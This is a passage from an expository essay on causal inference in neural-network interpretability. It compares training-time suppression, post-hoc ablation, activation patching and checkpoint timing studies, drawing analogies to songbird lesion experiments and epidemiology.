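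The experimenter also has to decide whether to keep the intervention in place for the final test. An experimenter who held a head's output at zero throughout training can leave the head off for the test or switch it back on, and the two choices may give different scores.

All four effects are averages over seeds. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend training with each seed under both conditions and averaging the per-seed differences. Pairing runs this way can make the estimate more precise without changing the quantity being estimated.

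The difference for a single seed can be erratic. One of Keskin's networks reached 99.5% accuracy when it never had the side pathway, but only 53.0% when Keskin removed the pathway after 5 passes through the data. It reached at least 89.2% when the pathway was removed after 10 or more passes. These results fit Keskin's view that the other cells come to depend on the pathway, but small disturbances can also change the outcome of a training run, and one run per condition cannot rule out that explanation.

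### The experimenter does not assign the mechanism

An experimenter can avoid confounding of the intervention by fixing a schedule in advance and comparing it with ordinary training across seeds, because nothing about a network can then influence which schedule it gets. If the average score is 8 points lower than under ordinary training, and the study has enough seeds to rule out chance, the schedule caused the difference.

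It does not follow that losing the mechanism caused it. The experimenter assigned a penalty, and the penalty may have changed other things as well:

penalty → mechanism → behaviour

penalty → something else → behaviour

The mechanism is a mediator. Blaming the whole fall on the mechanism requires the assumption that the penalty affects behaviour in no other way.

This assumption is the *exclusion condition* for an instrumental variable, which researchers use to study a treatment they cannot assign. In an example from Hernán and Robins, the treatment is quitting smoking, the outcome is weight, and the proposed instrument is the price of cigarettes. Price is a valid instrument if it is associated with quitting, affects weight only through quitting, and shares no causes with weight.

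A training penalty does well on two of these conditions. The experimenter can measure whether the mechanism got weaker, and by fixing the schedule in advance ensures that the penalty shares no causes with the outcome. But no measurement can prove the exclusion condition:

Y(ā, m̄) = Y(0̄, m̄) for every m̄

Here m̄ is the full history of the mechanism's strength. The final strength is not enough, because a mechanism that was needed early could have affected the outcome and then faded.

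Hernán and Robins explain why comparing penalised and unpenalised runs that ended up with equally strong mechanisms is not a valid test of the condition. The mechanism's strength is a collider, since both the penalty and the seed affect it. A run whose mechanism survived a heavy penalty probably had an unusual starting point, which may also affect the score.

A penalty can easily have side effects, because its gradient changes weights that other mechanisms also use. Adam and AdamW, two widely used optimisers, take smaller steps on weights whose recent gradients have been large, so a penalty that enlarges the gradients can slow down whatever else those weights are learning. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes an experiment that mixed internal representations between training examples. It lists altered gradients and changes to AdamW's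 running averages among the possible side effects it did not measure. For this reason, its title describes the framework as "interventional", where earlier versions used "causal".

Small side effects matter most when the penalty barely weakens the mechanism. The usual instrumental estimate divides the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the treatment. If a penalty removes a tenth of the mechanism and lowers the outcome by 1 point through a side effect, dividing by 0.1 makes the estimate wrong by 10 points. In the smoking example, people facing high prices were only 6 percentage points more likely to quit, and the estimated weight gain from quitting was 2.4 kg, with an interval from −36.5 to 41.3 kg. The estimate also requires another assumption, for example that the mechanism has about the same effect in every run.

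Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, complain that interpretability researchers rarely state such assumptions. None of the ten papers they audited had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of them. Two of the assumptions they list are closely related to exclusion: that patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits, and that ablation removes all the information it targets. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated section, but it adds little evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely mention such a section.

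Experimenters can make exclusion more plausible with control runs. They can apply an equally strong penalty to a component that should have nothing to do with the behaviour, to measure the effect of penalisation itself. They can also penalise networks that could not have formed the mechanism anyway, so any effect must come by another path. Neither control is conclusive, since a penalty might have side effects only in networks where the mechanism is forming.

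### Three ways to remove a mechanism

Hernán and Robins imagine a man who gains 20 kg between the ages of 35 and 40. He has a fatal heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but not if he gains it by eating more. "The effect of gaining 20 kg" is therefore not well defined, and consistency fails.

"The effect of removing the copying mechanism" has the same problem. One experimenter could penalise the attention pattern, so that training pushes the weights away from it. Another could clamp the heads, overwriting their output with a constant at every step. No gradient from the loss then reaches those heads, so they learn nothing useful, and the rest of the network adapts to the constant. A third could delete all repeated phrases from the training data, so that copying no longer helps reduce the loss.

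All three networks might end up without the mechanism but still behave differently. The penalised and clamped networks were trained on many repeated phrases, which pushed them to develop another way of continuing those phrases. The network trained on altered data had no such pressure, so it may do worse on a test of repeated phrases even if the missing mechanism was easy to replace. The change of data also breaks the exclusion condition, because it affects the behaviour through the lack of training examples as well as through the mechanism.

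The remedy is to define the treatment as the procedure, such as "this penalty on this attention pattern, at this strength, for the first 10,000 steps". The definition doesn't need every detail. Hernán and Robins remark that a study of running need not specify whether people run clockwise or anticlockwise round the park. They add that experts decide which details are irrelevant, and that later research may prove the experts wrong. Because a penalty and a clamp have different side effects, it is more reasonable to speak of the effect of losing the mechanism if both reduce accuracy by the same amount.

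The procedure also has to do what the experimenter claims it does. For example, if a penalty meant to remove a mechanism leaves a fifth of its strength in place, the experiment cannot show what happens when the mechanism is gone.

### A mechanism that learning can replace

Consider an invented network that scores 90 after ordinary training and 50 after post-hoc ablation of some mechanism. The ablation effect is −40. An experimenter then suppresses the mechanism throughout training, in many runs. In 80% of them the network learns a substitute and scores 90, and in the rest it scores 50. The average is

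0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82

and the total effect is −8. Both results are correct. The finished network relies on the mechanism for 40 points, while training without it costs 8 points on average. No individual run loses 8 points, though. Each loses either 40 or none.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives a reason to expect substitutes. It analyses a simplified network just after somebody deletes a piece of information that the network was using. Suppose the information had contributed to the output with coefficient β. The deletion cuts the coefficient to zero, so the network's errors now depend on the missing information, and the gradient points towards restoring it. With a squared-error loss, the first step restores

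η ‖Pw‖² β

where η is the learning rate and Pw is the part of the output weights that the deletion leaves intact. If η‖Pw‖² is 0.01, the first step recovers 1% of the loss. A more thorough deletion would not slow this down, because the formula does not depend on how well the deletion worked.

A small study could miss the −8 effect. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis suggest at least five seeds for small and medium-sized experiments and three for those that need a lot of compute. With five seeds, the chance that all five suppressed runs develop a substitute is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, in which case the experimenter would see no effect. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis warn against treating a non-significant difference as proof of no difference, and recommend an equivalence test, which requires the confidence interval for the average difference to fall inside a margin chosen in advance. But five runs that all score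 about 90 would easily pass that test, even though five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

Suppose the experimenter wants to know how much suppression lowers the score when no substitute makes up for it. The obvious method is to drop the suppressed runs that developed a substitute. The remaining suppressed runs score 50. Ordinary runs, which never develop the substitute in this example, score 90, so the difference is −40.

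This is the controlled direct effect, with the substitute held absent, if the runs that found a substitute would also have averaged 50 without it. That would be true if finding one were pure luck. It need not be true if some feature of a run affects both its chance of finding a substitute and its score without one. For example, suppose the experimenter measures each suppressed run's progress at step 1,000:

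| Early progress | Share of suppressed runs | Find a substitute | Score without a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 95% | 64 |
| Poor | 50% | 65% | 48 |

The overall figures have not changed. Substitutes still appear in 80% of runs, and the runs without one still average (2.5 × 64 + 17.5 × 48) / 20 = 50, because most of them are poor starters. But if the experimenter had blocked the substitute in every suppressed run, half would have scored 64 and half 48, for an average of 56, so the controlled direct effect is −34.

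That calculation is the g-formula, with early progress in place of the CD4 count. It works only if early progress captures everything that affects both the substitute and the score. The estimate would also rest on very few runs, since only one suppressed run in 40 is a good starter without a substitute.

Blocking the substitute in every run avoids these problems if the experimenter knows what the substitute is. But the block is another intervention that may have side effects, and the network may learn a third route.

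Paired seeds allow a more limited answer. The experimenter can compare the runs that found no substitute with ordinary training runs from the same seeds. The difference of −40 is a causal effect for those seeds, provided that the seed determines whether a run finds a substitute. The other seeds would not necessarily have lost as much.

Repeating runs also lets researchers measure the *natural direct effect*, which usually can't be measured in medicine. This is the effect of treatment when the mediator is held at the value it would have had without treatment. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Network Data with Graph Neural Network* (2026) credits Robins and Greenland (1992) and Pearl (2001) with the formal definitions of the controlled and natural direct effects. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) explains that, without further modelling assumptions, researchers cannot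 identify the natural direct effect when treatment changes a confounder of the mediator and the outcome, even if they measure the confounder. Suppressing a mechanism from early in training will nearly always change such a confounder. But an experimenter can still measure the effect by training a network normally, recording the substitute's strength at each step, and then repeating the run with the mechanism suppressed and the substitute held at the recorded values.

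### A mechanism needed only early

A temporarily needed mechanism gives a different pattern. Suppose that suppressing it early in training costs 40 points even if the experimenter then stops, while late suppression and post-hoc ablation cost nothing:

| Condition | Replaceable mechanism | Temporarily needed mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90 | 90 |
| Post-hoc ablation | 50 | 90 |
| Suppression throughout | 82 | 50 |
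| Early suppression only | 90, if the mechanism can still form later | 50 |
| Late suppression only | Depends on the time left to learn a substitute | 90 |

Post-hoc ablation and suppression throughout training rank the two mechanisms in opposite orders.

The early loss of 40 points still needs a control. A network may be fragile early in training, in which case disturbing any component might do as much damage. An equally strong penalty on an unrelated component, over the same steps, would test this. The harmless late suppression is also ambiguous by itself, because the network might have learned a substitute before training ended. The harmless post-hoc ablation makes this less likely, since it leaves no time for learning, although self-repair could still compensate for the missing component.

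### Branching two runs from one checkpoint

A direct way to study a time window is to train a network up to the start of the window, copy it, and treat only one of the copies. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis call their version of this design *branch-and-hold*:

1. Train a network to a chosen step and save its full state.
2. Copy that state into a control branch and a treated branch.
3. Make a single change in the treated branch.
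4. Give both branches the same examples in the same order for a set number of steps, then compare them.
5. Let both continue to the end of training and compare them again.

The experimenter repeats this with several seeds and averages the differences.

Saving only the weights is not enough. An optimiser with momentum moves the weights along a running average of past gradients,

vₜ = βvₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ

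where gₜ is the latest gradient. A gradient's influence on this average halves every log 0.5 / log β steps. That is about 7 steps if β is 0.9, 69 if it is 0.99 and 693 if it is 0.999. Restarting from the weights alone wipes these averages, which can change what the network learns next. If only the treated branch restarts this way, it has received two treatments.

The optimiser's averages also retain a penalty's gradients after the experimenter removes the penalty from the loss. Suppressing a mechanism this way for 200 steps may therefore affect the updates for hundreds more.

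*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a branching experiment. The treatment was 200 steps of training with triple the usual weight decay, which shrinks the weights. Each treated branch had a control with the same starting state, random seed and batches. At three checkpoints, the experimenters ran the control branch twice and required the two runs to match bit for bit. They also checked that no branch shared memory with the checkpoint it came from, because training a branch that did could have altered the checkpoint.

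This design gives nearly perfect exchangeability, but only for networks that have reached the chosen checkpoint by ordinary training. If the mechanism has already formed by then, branching cannot show whether the network could have learned without it. Extra branches from one checkpoint also cannot show what would happen with another seed. *Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning* (2026) reports 31,500 measurements from 750 saved states, but the states came from only 15 runs. If the effects at two states of the same run had a correlation of 0.2, the 750 states would provide about as much information as 69 independent ones.

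Branching doesn't guarantee exclusion either. Even when two branches differ only in the penalty, the penalty can affect behaviour through something other than the mechanism.

### Objectives that share an optimum

An experimenter can also change what training rewards. In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) proves a limit on what such experiments can show in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions.

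In one of Bacchiani's examples, an agent must cross a grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. If the agent steps on an activation square, it must also visit a reset square later. An experimenter might test whether this rule influenced training by weakening it, retraining the agent and comparing the two policies.

Bacchiani's theorem concerns a strict specification and a weaker one, where anything that satisfies the strict one also satisfies the weaker one. Training rewards the agent for satisfying its specification. If a policy satisfies the strict specification with certainty, it also satisfies the weaker one with certainty, and no policy can do better, so it is optimal under both. Training could then produce the same policy under either objective. If it produces different ones, Bacchiani argues, the difference may be only tie-breaking between equally good policies.

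Bacchiani also ran a comparison to which the theorem does not apply, between an objective that required the agent to visit the activation square and one that forbade it. The agent learned the rewarded behaviour in all 50 runs with each objective. The distance between the two sets of behaviour was 0.618 on a standard statistical measure, compared with a threshold of 0.026 for differences due to the seed.

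Tie-breaking can explain a difference in one pair of runs, but a consistent difference across many seeds is still an effect of the objective. In Bacchiani's own results, for example, two reward schemes for the grid task have exactly the same optimal policies, but one gives reward only at the end while the other also rewards progress. Over 50 seeds each, agents rewarded only at the end avoided the activation square more often than comparable agents did, and agents also rewarded for progress avoided it less often. The schemes led training towards different solutions even though neither solution received more reward than the other. The theorem therefore undercuts the inference that the objective required the behaviour, but the total effect of changing the objective is still real.

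The replaceable mechanism is a similar case. Suppose training minimises L + λR, where R is zero if the mechanism is absent and positive otherwise. A network with a perfect substitute has the lowest possible L and an R of zero, so it is optimal with or without the penalty. Real training usually stops short of an exact optimum, but the comparison still helps to explain the invented results. Ordinary training produces the mechanism because that solution is easier to reach, and the penalty leads most runs to the substitute instead.

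## Ablating a finished network: sudden removal in songbirds and language models

Male zebra finches learn a courtship song when they are young and repeat it for the rest of their lives. A brain area called HVC generates the song's timing, and another area, Nif, sends excitatory signals to HVC. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) removed Nif from this circuit in two ways and got conflicting results.

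In five birds they destroyed Nif on both sides with a toxin. The birds started singing again two days later, and their songs sounded much as they had before. In another five birds they injected Nif with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. These birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had degraded into something like the babbling of a young bird. The same dose had no effect when injected 0.3 to 0.5 mm above Nif, closer to HVC, so the degradation was probably not just due to the drug leaking into HVC.

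The birds with lesions had not sung on the first day, so they might have had the same trouble and recovered. To test this, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC on that side. Four of the 11 lesions were complete enough to analyse. HVC's background activity dropped immediately, then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours. The birds resumed singing after 1.3 hours on average, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. By the second day the song was back to normal.

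Practice cannot explain this, because the birds with lesions on both sides sang normally the first time they sang afterwards. Otchy and colleagues suggest that neurons in HVC adjusted their own excitability. They simulated HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons sets off the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons did not reach their firing threshold, and the signal slowed and often died out. Once the simulated neurons had adjusted their thresholds to restore their usual firing rates, the signal reached the end of the chain again. The real birds also sang more slowly and broke off early for a while after the lesion.

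The drug experiment shows that HVC could not work properly without Nif at that moment. The lesions show that the song does not depend on information that only Nif can supply. Otchy and colleagues call an area like this *permissive*: the behaviour needs its activity but gets no essential information from it. An *instructive* area supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks.

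Neither experiment shows whether a bird needs Nif to learn its song, but Otchy and colleagues cite evidence that it does. They found the same pattern in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex ruined the performance and permanent lesions left it intact, but rats need the motor cortex to learn the skill. The motor cortex is therefore needed only temporarily for this skill, though the silencing result alone would have suggested that it was part of the finished skill.

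Post-hoc ablation is more like the drug than the lesion, because the rest of the network has no chance to readjust.

### What goes in the component's place

An experimenter who ablates an attention head has to overwrite its output with something. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits the output on a text x into two parts:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average output over a reference set of texts, and δ(x) is the part specific to this text. The common ablation methods differ in which part they remove.

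| Method | Replacement for a(x) | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | μ | The part that is the same for every text |
| Resample ablation | a(x′), from an unrelated text x′ | A realistic output, but about the wrong text |
| Activation patching | a(x′), from a carefully matched text x′ | Whatever the two texts have in common |

The constant μ may be a network's closest equivalent to Nif's permissive input. It carries no information about the text, but later components may have learned to work with it present, so zero ablation can break them even if the head contributes nothing else.

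Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain patching with an example:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the network on the Louvre prompt and save the output of one component.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite that component's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
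5. Repeat for the other components.

Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, so patching preserves that shared information and changes only the landmark. Zeroing the component would remove all the information it carries.

Patching can go in either direction. *Denoising* copies an activation from the original prompt into a run on a corrupted one, which tests whether the component is sufficient. *Noising* copies the other way and tests whether the component is necessary.

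All these methods hold the weights, the text and every earlier component fixed, and let later components recompute from the altered input. Other methods hold more fixed. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes *pattern-preserving ablation*, which records every head's attention weights in an intact run and reimposes them during the ablated run. Later heads then attend to the same positions as before, but the information at those positions may have changed. *Path patching* lets the change reach only one chosen later component.

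The choice of replacement sometimes matters little. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablating the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems. Performance dropped by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, and each figure varied by 6 or 7 points between samples of questions. But the experiments in *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation because the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

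### Components that do the same job

In monkeys, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger a rapid eye movement. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, destroying one of these brain areas impairs such movements only temporarily, while destroying both causes lasting difficulty. Researchers who ablate a network's attention heads one at a time can easily miss two heads that compensate for each other in this way.

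*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes two such heads in a language model with 14 million weights. Both help the model disambiguate words. Ablating one reduced performance early in training, ablating the other reduced it later, and ablating both reduced it more consistently throughout.

In the extreme case, each component is enough by itself. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, and Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives a standard example. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and the bottle breaks. Either rock alone would have broken it, so removing one rock at a time reveals no cause.

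A network can behave this way when an output saturates. Suppose the probability of the correct word is σ(8a₁ + 8a₂ − 4), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a₁ and a₂ are 1 when two heads are active and 0 when they are ablated:

- both heads active: σ(12) = 1.000
- either head ablated: σ(4) = 0.982
- both ablated: σ(−4) = 0.018

Ablating either head costs less than 2 percentage points, and ablating both costs 98.

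Denoising would find these heads, since restoring either one brings the probability back to 0.982. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that when a behaviour instead needs two components together, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one does nothing. They and Mueller therefore recommend using both noising and denoising. Mueller also recommends ablating sets of components, though nobody can test every set. A network with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs of heads and 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets.

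It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components that push in the same direction usually add up, so removing one has at least a small effect.

### Self-repair

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had missed. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller classifies self-repair as an example. In self-repair, a backup component does little until an experimenter ablates the main one.

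In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a language model with 7 billion weights. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner plays, and ablated its layers one at a time by resampling. The outcome measure was the logit of the model's top-ranked next word, which is the word's score before conversion to a probability.

A layer's *direct effect* is what the layer itself adds to the logit, with every other component held fixed. Its *total effect* also includes the response of later layers. The total effect was often much smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of information. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in how much later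 layers compensated.

Some of this self-repair came from a later attention layer that began to contribute more. The rest came from MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. Late MLP layers often lower the score of the preferred word, and after an ablation they lowered it less. The model repaired itself even though it had trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn self-repair from dropout.

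In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text from the training data. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes later components overcompensated and the prediction improved.

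Part of self-repair is simple arithmetic. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides its running record by a number S proportional to the record's size. Ablating a head usually makes the record smaller, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains is scaled up. If no other component responds, then:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution, without any backup component. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling explains up to about 30% of self-repair on average. They first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but came to suspect that much of it might be a by-product of ablation.

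Another part comes from later components that cancel earlier ones. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and a later component reads this and subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the head looks less important than its direct effect suggests. With Chen and colleagues' vestigial head, the subtraction continues after the ablation, which makes a useless head look essential.

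Cancelling of this sort seems to be normal in many models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found it between neighbouring layers in five of seven model families, without any ablation. On average, the outputs of neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity of about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Ablating a layer may therefore also remove the reason for the next layer's correction.

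Rushing and Nanda think that searches can mostly still find the important heads despite self-repair. A few heads matter far more than the rest, and they still stand out when self-repair hides a large fraction of their effect. Searches are more likely to misclassify borderline heads.

### Activations the network never met in training

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an ablation or a patch can create activations that no text would produce. Suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted as a point, always lie within a distance r of some centre. Measured from that centre, one text puts them at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Combining the first value from one text with the second from the other gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so never occurs naturally, even though each value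 does on its own. Mean ablation has a similar weakness. If the activations are spread evenly around a circle, their mean is its centre, where no actual activation lies.

Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if later layers ignore it. For a layer that multiplies its input h by a matrix W, adding v to h does not change the output if Wv = 0. They call a departure pernicious if it activates a pathway that the network does not normally use, in which case the patched network may give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

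Liu and Chen (2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) tested for this by planting pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every normal test prompt, so only an intervention could activate them. The worst results came from a method that searches for the part of an activation whose replacement best flips the answer. On a task about "he" and "she", 81–100% of the method's successes came mainly through the planted pathway for three of the four kinds of pathway. Measuring how far the patched activation was from normal ones did not help identify these cases.

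Results looked better in models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% for one task, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from using the directions that normally carry the answer. Their check can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its own range but the combination is abnormal.

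Zero ablation seems especially likely to cause problems. Rushing and Nanda looked at the words where one head in a small Pythia model contributed most. Zeroing the head scaled up the remaining signal on all of these words, while resampling did so on 91% of them. They advise against zero ablation for this reason.

### Random heads, and the difference between an effect and a role

Researchers commonly check an ablation by also ablating randomly chosen heads. In the Llama-3.1-8B experiment, removing five random heads lowered the mathematics score by 6.0 ± 5.8%, while removing the five selected heads lowered it by 40.6%. The damage therefore depended on which heads were removed.

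Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, used the same control for the copying mechanism. In each of eight small models, he zeroed the head that best matched the copying pattern and compared the damage with that from zeroing 24 random heads. In three models, the damage was 9.6, 4.3 and 2.1 standard deviations above the random average. In the GPT-2 family, the effect was weak or not significant. The first three results all had a p-value of 0.04, the smallest possible with 24 random heads (1/25), so the test cannot distinguish a strong result from a borderline one. Ablating the MLP layer beside the head did as much damage or more. Saldaña Ulloa concludes that the copying mechanism is causally involved, but does not claim that attention matters more than the MLPs.

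*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites the songbirds and self-repair to argue that the effect of removing a component does not reveal its role. A head whose removal ruins copying might do the copying, direct another head's attention, or supply a constant that later layers depend on. The paper recommends stating the component's supposed operation, then predicting which later quantities an intervention should and should not change.

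It gives the example of mice preparing to move, when both halves of the brain show preparatory activity. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Each half can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one half could not have shown this.

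Removing a component can even improve a model's performance. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) reports that ablating a few selected heads raised the arithmetic accuracy of a model called SmolLM3 from 70.4% to 83.5%. The test questions weren't used to select the heads, so the gain isn't just luck in choosing them. The heads clearly affect arithmetic, but this is no reason to think that their role is to do it. They may be useful for other kinds of text.

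### The question that ablation answers

Ablation is still the right kind of experiment for finding out what a particular network uses now, because suppressing the mechanism during training would produce a different network. Ablation can give the right answer even when the network self-repairs. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by 0.2, then 0.2 is the correct effect of switching the head off, but it would be a mistake to report it as the head's contribution to the intact network. *Thinking Sparks!* describes its experiments as tests of how switching off certain heads changes benchmark scores.

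Mueller defends ablation on similar grounds. Some other philosophical theories of causation reduce to correlation, and many exist because it is hard to observe what would have happened otherwise, though this is easy in a neural network. Mueller concludes that researchers should keep using such tests but interpret them more carefully.

### Retraining after an ablation

In a design intermediate between ablation and training-time suppression, the experimenter ablates the mechanism in a finished network, then resumes training with the mechanism still ablated, because gradient descent might otherwise rebuild it. An intact copy gets the same extra training as a control, and a third copy with a random component removed shows how well the network recovers from damage in general.

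In the earlier notation, ablation gives the score Y(0, W₁), where W₁ is the rest of the network as it developed alongside the mechanism. Retraining then gradually changes W₁. Suppose the score falls from 90% to 40% after ablation and climbs back to 85% with retraining. Then the network used the mechanism and could learn to do without it, but a new network might not have been able to learn the task without it. W₁ may contain parts that could develop only while the mechanism was there, and retraining starts with those parts in place.

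Otchy and colleagues measured how their birds adapted after the removal. HVC's background activity recovered within hours and the song by the second day. By the third day, activity during singing differed from the original pattern by no more than the recordings' normal drift. In the simulation, each neuron restored only its own firing rate, with no feedback about the song. Retraining a network, by contrast, uses the loss, which is feedback about the behaviour, so it can build a new solution as well as recalibrate the old one. Mean ablation already recalibrates the network crudely by restoring the constant part of the head's output.

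Some of Keskin's networks lost their side pathway partway through training, and most of these still learned the task. This comes closer to retraining a finished network after ablation, but these partly trained networks may have adapted more easily than finished ones would.

A recovered score also does not show how the network recovered. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes songbirds in which experimenters permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then returned almost to their original form. After the songs recovered, individual HVC neurons still fired less than normal when the birds were not singing, and one HVC rhythm was still unusually strong. An experimenter has to examine a retrained network's internal computation again to find out whether it has rebuilt the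 old mechanism or found another.

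## Reading causes from the checkpoints of undisturbed runs

Researchers often study how mechanisms develop without intervening in training. Several groups have published checkpoints from completed runs, which others can use to measure when a mechanism or behaviour first appears. If the mechanism appears shortly before the behaviour, researchers often take the order as evidence that the mechanism causes the behaviour. For example, the attention heads responsible for copying appear shortly before language models get much better at using earlier text.

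Order in time can rule a cause out, because a mechanism cannot have produced a behaviour that was already there. It is much weaker evidence that a mechanism produced a later behaviour, since many things develop at once. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes of Pythia. These models begin to give non-random answers to test questions around step 1,000. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that at least four kinds of attention head, as well as preferences about the order of adjectives, emerge between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in this period, so each of these developments can be dated only to one of five checkpoints, and a mechanism can easily precede a behaviour by coincidence.

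The order also depends on where the researcher sets the thresholds. Suppose a mechanism's strength and a model's accuracy grow along the same curve, reaching 10% of their final levels at step 1,000 and 50% at step 3,000. A researcher who dates the mechanism from the 10% mark and the behaviour from the 50% mark will place the mechanism 2,000 steps earlier.

### Information that a network holds but may not use

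In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested whether information inside a network influences behaviour as soon as a researcher can detect it. The study covered six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, on four families of tasks at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

Xun first trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that tries to recover the target information from the network's activations. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored at least 0.99 for every model size from step 1,000 onwards. The networks' own answers, scored the same way, improved much later. The largest model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.91, passing 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

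The third measurement was an intervention. A probe finds a direction w in activation space along which the two kinds of example differ. Xun replaced the activations a with a + λw and measured how much the score of the correct answer changed relative to those of competing answers. As a control, Xun did the same with random directions of the same length.

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the probe's direction had no more effect than a random one. In four others it made the answers worse, all at checkpoints within the first 2,000 steps. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000. Even if the direction never had any effect, about two of the 48 results would look significant by chance.

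Using the probe to date the mechanism would have placed it before the behaviour in the larger models, even though the probe's direction had almost no measurable influence at that point. The claim in the paper's subtitle, that representations become readable before they become causal, has less support. For most models the direction never gained a measurable influence, so there is no date when it became causal to compare with the date when it became readable. Xun reports that readability came first in all 11 cases, but the definition of these cases already requires their milestones to follow the expected order. The study's preregistered tests of whether onset shifts with model size or over training were both indeterminate.

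Some of the null results may reflect limits of the method. Xun puts the noise floor for the largest model at 0.033, about twice the largest effect found at any size. The edit also had the same length at every checkpoint while the activations grew. In the largest model, the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction rose from 0.038 to 2.16, so an edit of length 1 was 26 times the typical size at the first checkpoint and less than half of it at the last. Adding the direction is hardly the same treatment early and late in training, and the early harm might come from pushing activations far outside their normal range.

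Timing studies also depend on correctly labelled files. Before collecting results, Xun compared the checkpoints' contents and found that, in a widely copied set for one Pythia model, files labelled with different steps held identical weights.

### Moving a head between checkpoints

A network that reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found that Pythia models go through a period early in training when they prefer "John", the repeated name. Accuracy at choosing between the two names fell to 32% in the model with 160 million weights and 29% in the one with 410 million, both at step 2,000, and to 36% in the one with 1 billion, at step 1,000. Meanwhile, the 160M model's loss on ordinary text kept falling. Dahiya and Blondin also examined nine more 160M runs, and all of them had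 the same dip.

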